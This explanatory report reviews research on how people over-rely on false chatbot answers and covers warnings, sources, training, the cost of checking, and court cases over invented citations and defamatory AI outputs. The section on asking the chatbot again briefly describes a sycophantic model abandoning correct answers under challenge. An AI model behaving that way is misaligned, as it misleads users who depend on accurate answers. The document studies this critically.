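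On the logic questions, the reminder did better than the more elaborate features. People with plain advice were 1.17 times as likely to follow good advice as bad. The reminder raised this ratio to 1.62, and no other feature improved it significantly. The reminder also added almost no reading time. People who saw it gained less confidence after following bad advice than after following good advice, which did not happen in any other group.

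This is surprising because the same words appeared on every answer, so they didn't indicate which ones were wrong. The reminder may have made people read the reasoning more carefully, which could help on the logic questions because they contained everything needed to find the flaw. The reminder didn't significantly improve the ratio on the jars, where careful reading helps less. The result on the logic questions is fragile, because it only just reached significance ($p = 0.04$) and the researchers didn't correct for the many comparisons they made.

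Each person saw the reminder only four times. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and every answer carries the reminder, 19 out of 20 reminders will appear on correct answers. Regular users may stop noticing it within days, although no experiment here lasted long enough to test this. Bo and colleagues suggest varying the wording, or showing the reminder only where errors are especially common.

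Many users already know what the warning says. In the medical experiment, many of the people with no uncertainty display checked answers anyway because they knew that chatbots make things up. They still accepted about half of the wrong answers. (Companies may also have legal reasons to display a warning, whatever its effect on readers.)

### What the main chatbots show

The major assistants already combine several of these features. Villavicencio and colleagues say that warnings about mistakes are ubiquitous on the main platforms. Kim and colleagues list ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot among the products that link to sources. According to Palod and colleagues, reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the model's reasoning, while DeepSeek R1 shows the full text.

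A product that can show sources doesn't always do so. When Kim and colleagues prepared their materials in the summer of 2024, ChatGPT gave no sources for any of their 12 questions, even with web browsing allowed, while Perplexity gave five to ten for each.

When sources do appear, they usually come with an explanation. In the Theta experiment, when the AI's answer was wrong, people who saw both were correct 23.1% of the time, hardly better than the 21.8% for an answer with nothing attached. The combination mainly made people accept more right answers, which is valuable when an assistant is usually right.

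### How the features compare

Each cell in the table gives the figure without the feature, then with it. The studies used different questions and different people, so changes within a row are more informative than differences between rows. The figures for the medical questions come from the calculation above. The figures for the logic questions cover only advice that conflicted with a person's first answer.

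| Feature and study | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted figures, Spatharioti and colleagues | 26% → 53–58% | Not measured | Some extra |
| Highlighted words, Villavicencio and colleagues | 48% → 42% | 17% → 12% | No clear change |
| Highlighted words, Bo and colleagues | 44% → 62% | 34% → 48% | Longer |
| Explanation, Kim and colleagues | 22% → 17% | 33% → 22% | No clear change |
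| Sources, Kim and colleagues | 22% → 32% | 33% → 27% | 11 to 30 seconds more |
| Arguments for and against, Palod and colleagues | 46% → 53% | 40% → 32% | Not reported |
| Answer withheld, Bo and colleagues | 44% → 63% | 34% → 42% | Much longer |
| Reminder to verify, Bo and colleagues | 44% → 56% | 34% → 29% | About the same |

Highlighted words had opposite effects in two of the experiments. They made people more cautious about advice on a logic question they had already answered themselves, but more accepting of a medical answer they read without first committing to their own. This difference in procedure may explain the results, because a doubtful reader who already has an answer can keep it. The experiments also differed in subject matter and design, so a deployer can't assume that either result would hold in its own product.

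Three features improved both columns, but the evidence for them is uneven. The evidence for showing arguments for and against comes from very small groups, and the reminder worked on only one of two tasks. Sources have the best support, from a larger, preregistered experiment. They added less than half a minute per question. Even so, people who had sources and no explanation accepted 68% of the wrong answers, mostly without opening a link.

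## Can people be trained to recognise and check false answers?

Links to sources mainly help people who open them, and most people in the experiment with the Theta chatbot never did. Schools and employers could instead try to teach people to doubt and check answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate three things that such training might change. Doubt, which they call skepticism, means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means comparing the answer with another source, which people can attempt without finding the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects people's decisions.

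Improving one of these steps may do little for the next. Suppose people doubt 60% of the false answers they read, check half of those they doubt, find the error in 80% of those checks and act on it 90% of the time. They then catch about 22% of the false answers (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). If a lesson leads them to doubt 80% of false answers but changes nothing else, they still catch only about 29%. The lesson could do harm if it also makes people doubt true answers and reject them without checking.

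People can become more doubtful of AI without relying on it any less. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) that taught participants to distrust AI as a source. Participants' general trust in AI fell, but specific false statements written by AI influenced them as much as before.

Checking can also fail when people misjudge whether a source supports an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, giving 736 pairs of answers. They also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer. When physicians had been right on their own and the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 92% of the time if they judged that none of the sources supported it, but only 35% of the time if they judged that at least one did. Physicians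 who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

### Lessons about AI

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. They randomly chose 19 students to read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. Each student then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

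Students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, significantly more than the other group's 19.1%. The groups were so small that the data fit anything from a 27-point fall in the share of wrong solutions accepted to a 13-point rise. If the measured differences are accurate, the formula used earlier for hedges implies that the lesson would improve students' decisions only when more than 71% of ChatGPT's solutions are wrong.

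Students who rejected a wrong solution usually failed to find the right one. They had to choose from four other answers, and across both groups they chose correctly in 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The students took the test straight after reading, so we don't know whether any effect lasted. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, and suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments.

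A longer lesson with practice had clearer effects. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues ran a two-hour workshop at a French school for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a good reply, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 116 pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Of these, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

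| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score for final answers (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct, but they were not significantly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop may mainly have helped pupils act on problems they had noticed.

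Classes attended according to the school's timetable rather than at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, and the researchers didn't measure whether pupils did so or what share of false answers they accepted. Two days is also too short to show that the new habits last.

Even much longer training doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, every physician had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered ways of evaluating a model's output, according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into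 the advice for one randomly chosen group, and that group did significantly worse. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

### Feeling informed and knowing what to doubt

Some studies measure whether training worked by asking people how much they know about AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 American adults played the role of a language model being trained. They rated their AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 for a control group of 133.

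Such ratings may be only weakly related to how well people use a chatbot. In the French study, pupils' opinions of AI, including how well they thought they knew its limits, had almost no correlation (0.01) with their scores on the science problems. The Estonian students who read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but were no better at deciding when to accept its solutions. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that AI-literate users overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

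Training that stresses risk can also lower trust without showing people which answers to doubt. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that explaining the risks of language models reduced trust in them for health information by a little under half a standard deviation. Overall, participants did not become more confident about when to rely on AI. Those who already knew more about AI did become more confident, while those who knew less mostly lost trust.

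Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested whether people perform better when told to be sceptical of an AI's advice. According to TRR 318, the German research centre where they work, participants sorted geometric shapes with advice from an AI that became less reliable during the experiment. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

More specific information may work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues that gave users descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. In three kinds of task, these descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately. A lesson based on this approach might teach that invented references and outdated facts are common, and give examples of each.

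Teaching people which topics AI systems often get wrong assumes that they will then doubt answers on those topics even when nothing looks wrong. Blanchard and colleagues call this category-based skepticism, as opposed to doubt prompted by something odd in the answer itself. None of the studies they reviewed compared error-prone topics with safer ones in the same experiment, so we don't yet know whether people limit their doubt to the error-prone topics.

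### What people learn from experience

Most users have no training and learn about errors by using chatbots. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey in which 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations and 14% weren't sure. Of those who had, 58% mentioned poor content as the main sign, but people who identify errors this way will miss the well-written ones.

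Less obvious errors are also easier to believe. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of genuine answers, answers with minor hallucinations and answers with major ones. They rated the genuine answers highest and those with major hallucinations lowest, which suggests that people can tell true from false to some extent without training.

Experience can make a chatbot seem more reliable than it is, because users don't notice every false answer. If 5% of its answers are false and a user notices one in five of these, the chatbot will appear to be wrong 1% of the time. However, Kaur suggests in *The Impact of ChatGPT on Reliance on AI Advice*, a thesis based on two studies, that experience with ChatGPT improves appropriate reliance. This could happen when users find out which answers were wrong, as programmers often do when they run code.

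The errors people do notice can have a lasting effect. Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) had people bet on whether an AI system's answers were right, with its confidence shown. A few confidently wrong answers damaged people's trust and their performance at betting, and recovery was very slow. Losing trust in a system that gives misleading confidence scores is reasonable, but people who stay distrustful after the scores improve will reject good answers.

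Whether someone checks an answer may depend more on the person than on the answer. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered half of them correctly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two people opened non-AI websites for every question, 63 never did, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others.

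People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference, so people weren't saving their checks for the false answers. (The researchers measured trust after the task, so the task itself may have affected it.)

Participants who said they were more familiar with AI did better when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do significantly worse when it was right. They weren't significantly more likely to open other sources, so they may have judged the answers better or made better use of what they found.

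### Leaving the page

Web-literacy courses teach lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about it. Wineburg and colleagues (2022) found that six lessons on this improved American high-school students' judgement of online sources. Students can look up the reputation of a website's owner, but a chatbot's answer has no such owner, so users have to look up the claim itself.

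In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people were better at detecting hallucinations when they saw web search results alongside a language model's output. They also thought less of the model. This is awkward for developers because a feature that exposes errors makes their product look worse.

Searching online can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading news article as true. People with low digital literacy were especially likely to find unreliable results.

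In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, opening more websites was not associated with higher accuracy, perhaps because of how they chose the questions. They picked questions on which online sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common but misleading search results. One question was which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito, which is a kind of animal rather than an individual. Someone who searches for the deadliest animal will find many pages that seem to confirm the wrong answer.

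People should therefore choose a source carefully and compare it with the exact wording of the question. They seem to prefer finding their own sources, since the chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened.

### Asking the chatbot again

Asking "are you sure?" is quicker than searching, but the model may defend a false answer because it is more confident in text that appears as its own, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. A sycophantic model may instead treat the question as disagreement and give up a correct answer. The user can't tell from the reply whether the model has reconsidered the facts, so the reply doesn't show whether the original answer was correct.

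Asking the original question again in a new conversation avoids both problems. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete. If they agree, the model may be repeating its mistake, as one did on a trivia question about where the ambulance originated. Meyer and colleagues recommend using a model's confidence to decide when to check an outside source, but not treating agreement between answers or a single confidence score as evidence of truth.

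### Asking a second model

A second model from another company might not repeat the first one's mistakes. How much its agreement is worth depends on how often the two share errors. Suppose the first model is wrong 10% of the time, and the second repeats 90% of its right answers. If the second also repeats a tenth of its wrong answers, the share of false answers among those they agree on is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.10}{0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 1.2\%$$

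If the second model repeats 60% of the wrong answers, the share is 6.9%, not much lower than the original 10%. The two models may have learned from much of the same text, and if both search the web, they may read the same inaccurate page.

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, which used browser records, people who opened more AI sources, such as another chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, were more accurate overall. The benefit was clear when the first chatbot was right but not statistically significant when it was wrong, so second opinions may have mostly confirmed right answers. But participants chose whether to consult another AI, and the researchers had picked questions that chatbots tend to get wrong. On easier questions, a second model might correct the first more often.

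Disagreement between models is more informative, because conflicting answers can't both be right. It doesn't show which answer is wrong, so the user still needs another source.

### When is a check worth the cost?

Nobody can check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. A user has to weigh the cost of a check against the loss it might prevent. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is wrong, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer, $c$ the chance that a check would catch the error and $k$ the cost of checking. A check is worth making if

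$$p \times L \times c > k$$

Suppose a wrong answer would cost \$500, a check catches 80% of errors, and the user's time for the check is worth \$10. If 5% of such answers are wrong, a check saves 0.05 × \$500 × 0.8 = \$20 on average, so it pays. At an error rate of 1% it saves only \$4, so it doesn't. The break-even error rate is

$$p = \frac{k}{cL} = \frac{10}{0.8 \times 500} = 2.5\%$$

Whether checking is worthwhile depends as much on how well people check as on the size of the loss, so better checking skills make it worthwhile in more cases. If people catch 35% of errors, the break-even error rate rises to 5.7%, and checking no longer pays at an error rate of 5%. A check can also persuade someone to reject a right answer. If that happened with 2% of right answers and cost \$500 each time, it would add \$9.50 to the average cost of a check at a 5% error rate, leaving a net gain of only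 50 cents.

A confidence flag can improve the decision by separating answers into two groups with different error rates. In the earlier example, 5% of an assistant's 1,000 answers were false. The rate was 16% among flagged answers, which is above the 2.5% threshold, and 1.9% among the rest, which is below it. The table uses the same costs and an 80% catch rate.

| Answers checked | Cost of checking | Loss prevented | Net gain |
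|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | \$10,000 | \$20,000 | \$10,000 |
| The 225 marked | \$2,250 | \$14,000 | \$11,750 |
| The 775 unmarked | \$7,750 | \$6,000 | −\$1,750 |

Users seldom know the error rate for the kind of question they are asking. Published averages are a poor substitute because error rates vary widely by question, as they did in the EBU's study of news answers. Test scores are also hard to use. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what 85% accuracy on MMLU, the exam-style test described earlier, would mean to an everyday user, and suggests simpler summaries of how a model is likely to perform.

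Users could keep their own record of a system's errors, but it would take a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2.5%, a user would have to check about 120 answers of the same kind and find no errors, assuming the checks were perfect. A new version of the model could make the record out of date.

Without a reliable error rate, a user can assume a low one and consider how much a mistake would cost. If at least 1% of answers are wrong, a \$10 check that catches 80% of errors is worth paying for whenever a mistake would cost more than \$1,250. That would justify checking a clause in a house purchase but probably not the year a film came out.

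## Who is legally liable when someone relies on a false answer?

Courts sometimes shift the loss from a false answer away from the person who acted on it, although the earlier calculations about checking assumed that this person bears it. They seldom have a rule written for AI, so they look at the duties the parties already owed each other. An airline, for example, must take care not to mislead its customers, and a lawyer must not mislead a judge. A stranger whom a chatbot falsely accuses of embezzlement has no contract with anyone involved and may have to sue for defamation.

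### A company and its customer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied for the reduction within a week of buying the first ticket. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

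In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on it.

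Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which requires the company to owe the customer a duty of care and negligently make an untrue or misleading statement. The customer must reasonably rely on the statement and lose something as a result. Selling flights to Moffatt created the duty, and Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He also accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full price.

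Air Canada's best point about reliance was that Moffatt could have found the mistake with one click, because the chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy. Rivers rejected this because customers have no reason to trust one part of a company's website more than another, and shouldn't have to check one against the other. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the cost of two bereavement fares with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

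The Air Canada decision doesn't make a company liable for every false answer. Negligence depends on how much care the company took, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. It also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot and corrected errors promptly would have a better defence. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

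PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) says that courts hold companies liable for chatbot errors, but it bases that claim on this one decision. Its other main example never reached a court. In April 2025 the support bot at Cursor, which makes coding software, told a customer that each subscription was limited to one device. The bot had invented the rule, and a Cursor founder corrected it on Reddit. A legal analysis on Mondaq notes that a Canadian small-claims decision doesn't bind American courts.

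The same analysis suggests how an American court might judge whether reliance was reasonable. A chatbot that gives a company's office hours on a public page invites little reliance, but one inside a customer's account that addresses her by name and gives her a payment deadline invites much more. A general notice about possible errors may count for less in the second case. A customer can also lose a legal right by relying on a false answer. Under the federal rules for credit cards, a lender generally has to receive formal written notice of a billing error within 60 days of the statement. If a bank's chatbot wrongly confirms that it has opened a dispute, the customer could miss that deadline.

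California has legislated against Air Canada's argument. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the loss.

### A lawyer, the client and the court

When lawyers rely on a false answer in court, judges hold the lawyers responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers pursuing an injury claim against an airline filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the court demanded copies, they asked ChatGPT again and submitted the text it produced, which did not verify that the decisions existed.

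Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, reports that the judge punished them partly for standing by the invented cases after others had questioned them.

England's High Court explained the lawyer's duty more fully in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a junior barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim. She denied using AI to prepare it, though she later said she might have drawn on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. In the second, a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 citations put before the court were to cases that didn't exist. One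 of the invented decisions carried the name of the judge hearing the application. The client had found the citations partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had copied them without checking.

The court held lawyers responsible for checking because they already had that duty. A lawyer answers for research by a trainee or material from an internet search, and the judges saw no reason to treat a chatbot differently. Courts also depend on lawyers to cite real law, because false citations make the opponent and the judge spend time looking for cases that don't exist. Checking is easy, since the National Archives publishes English judgments online for free. The judges therefore gave little weight to the argument that Forey's chambers may have lacked textbooks and paid databases.

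In an earlier tax case, a tribunal had advised people without lawyers to tell an AI tool not to answer if it was unsure. The High Court did not think this materially reduced the risk, which is consistent with Moon's finding that small models barely respond to a stated confidence threshold. The judges accepted only a check against an authoritative source. They also noted that the profession had published plenty of guidance, which had not been enough on its own.

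The penalties depend on a distinction similar to the earlier one between a lie and an error, but applied to the lawyer instead of the model. A lawyer who carelessly files a false citation can expect a referral to the regulator and may have to pay the other side's wasted costs. Contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, requires the lawyer to know that the material is false or to lack an honest belief that it is true. The court decided that Forey's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them, partly because she was junior. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre she worked with to pay £2,000 each.

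When a lawyer relies on a false answer, the client can lose more than the lawyer does. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had not checked the citations himself, which would have taken five hours at five minutes per case. He filed two more documents with false citations after the court questioned the first. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. A client in this position may be able to sue the lawyer for professional negligence, as the English Bar Council warned its members in 2024.

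Buying a specialist tool doesn't remove the duty to check its answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research systems hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases even when they retrieved real documents. Judges also miss false AI output. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi who issued an order with an invented citation and statements from nonexistent people, after a law clerk had used an AI tool. An appeals court took the case away from him in October 2026.

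*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had recorded 2,334 decisions worldwide involving such hallucinations by late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

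Part of the fall may come from delays in recording cases. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases in the database on 12 October. If both totals are right, the database grew by 150 cases in about six weeks. That is more than the 117 cases it held for the whole last quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were older cases.

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. It can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed or how many filings used AI without error. Charlotin thinks the number is fairly small, all things considered. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by the end of October.

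Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people in Charlotin's database had no lawyer. They have no professional licence to lose, but courts can still penalise them. In one English case from 2025, two people representing themselves relied on a summary of a non-existent judgment. The judge narrowly decided against contempt proceedings because he doubted anyone could prove they knew the judgment was fake.

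### A developer and someone it falsely describes

A chatbot may falsely accuse someone of a crime even if that person has never used it. Under American law, a defamation claimant must show that a false statement of fact about them reached someone else, that the defendant was at fault and, usually, that the statement caused harm. A private person may only need to prove negligence, but a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

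The first major test was *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that this was wrong and didn't publish it. Walters still sued OpenAI, but he lost.

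Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* lists three separate grounds for the decision. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, that Walters hadn't proved negligence, let alone actual malice, and that he had admitted he suffered no loss. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence.

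The warnings mattered to the first ground, but Riehl had much more than a standard notice to alert him. He had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and he sat on the foundation's board. AEI, an American think tank, notes that ChatGPT had also displayed messages that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit and had no information from the period when it was filed. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that a standard notice would protect OpenAI if the reader knew none of this. Goldman also points out that the judge measured OpenAI's care against industry practice, which OpenAI strongly influences.

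Later claimants have stronger facts. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a suit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. Wolf River alleges that Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Customers then cancelled contracts, and Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million. A federal court returned the case to the Minnesota courts in January 2026.

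James Keene, an author who once served 17 months for a marijuana offence, is suing Google for at least $250 million over an AI Overview that described him as serving a life sentence for killing three women. According to World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*, he says that he warned Google repeatedly and that the statements stayed up for at least two months. In September 2026 a federal court in Illinois accepted two of Google's grounds for dismissal, rejected two others and let Keene file an amended complaint. The warnings could matter a lot if he has to prove actual malice, because a company that has received a detailed complaint can't easily claim ignorance.

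In July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss a claim by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck had settled an earlier chatbot suit, according to Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge left the new legal questions open. One concerns Starbuck's allegation that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, which he says he learned from the chatbot. A chatbot's account of its own design may be as unreliable as its other answers, so he will presumably need better evidence at trial.

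Section 230, a 1996 law, usually protects American websites from liability for what other people post. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, argue that it doesn't cover text a company's own AI generates. Their argument is strongest when the AI adds an accusation that none of its sources contains, and weaker when the AI repeats a claim from a website.

Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* describes how German courts have been debating a similar distinction. In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that linked two publishers to fraud, although none of the cited pages did. Google argued that users could check the sources (most people in the Theta experiment never opened one). The court rejected this argument because the overview read as a complete statement. Google announced an appeal but then settled.

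In September a court in Aachen followed Munich. Google's AI Mode had wrongly attributed another man's criminal proceedings to a local doctor. The doctor had explained the mistake to Google, which decided to do nothing. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but it acted without hearing from Google, which can still challenge the order. In June a Berlin court had taken a different view in a trademark case, treating AI Overviews as a new format of search result rather than as Google's own statements. The overview in that case repeated its sources accurately, so the decisions may be compatible, but no higher German court has settled the matter.

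In England, someone in Walters's position would probably lose too. Tedone (2026), a lawyer who works on reputation cases, notes that the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when the only reader disbelieved the statement. Chatbots also give different people different answers, so a claimant may struggle to prove how many saw the false one.

A false answer about a person can also break European data-protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate whether or not anybody believed the error. The privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator in 2024 that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI couldn't correct it. In 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. The group argued that a disclaimer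 doesn't make inaccurate data lawful. A regulator can order a correction or impose a fine, but a person who wants compensation usually has to go to court.

### A developer and a user who is harmed

Suppose a chatbot's answer recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and a user takes it. For a negligence claim, she would have to prove that the developer was careless. A product liability claim is easier in one respect, because she would have to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that anyone was at fault.

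The EU's 1985 product liability rules left it unclear whether software was a product. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly defines software as a product, however the developer supplies it, and its preamble names AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still govern earlier ones. If the developer fails to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

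A false answer still doesn't clearly count as a defective product, because the preamble excludes "information" from the definition of a product, giving the content of e-books and media files as examples. The EU's Court of Justice had drawn a similar line in *VI v Krone* (2021), when it held that bad advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction.

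A developer could argue that a wrong dose is likewise just information. The patient could reply that a newspaper only prints advice somebody wrote, whereas a chatbot's function is to generate the answer, so an answer that poisons people is a malfunction. The patient's argument seems stronger, especially if the developer promoted the chatbot for health questions, but the directive is too new for any court to have ruled on it.

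The directive also covers only some kinds of loss. It compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work at all. It would not cover Moffatt's airfare or the harm to Walters's reputation. Such claims depend on national law, and in 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

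American product liability is mostly state law, and it has the same difficulty with information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. The court suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product.

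A federal judge in Florida applied the distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 she allowed product liability claims over defects in the app's design, but not over the ideas or expression in it. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling. Under this approach, a user who took a wrong dose might have a stronger claim over a missing safeguard than over the answer that gave the dose.

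### Duties before anyone is harmed

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm and doesn't give an injured person a claim for damages. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants, assess people's credit or help judges research the law. A lawyer's research tool isn't high-risk, and an ordinary chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it about medicines.

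Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give deployers enough information to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's accuracy, the measures used to test it, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. This would help deployers who currently get little such information. But the article doesn't require a confidence score for each answer, or evidence that such a score separates true answers from false ones. Deployers also don't have to pass all of the information on to users.

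Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to disregard or override an output, and to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Awareness alone wasn't enough in the medical experiment described earlier. The power to override helps more, provided the person has time to check the output and another source to check it against.

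These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

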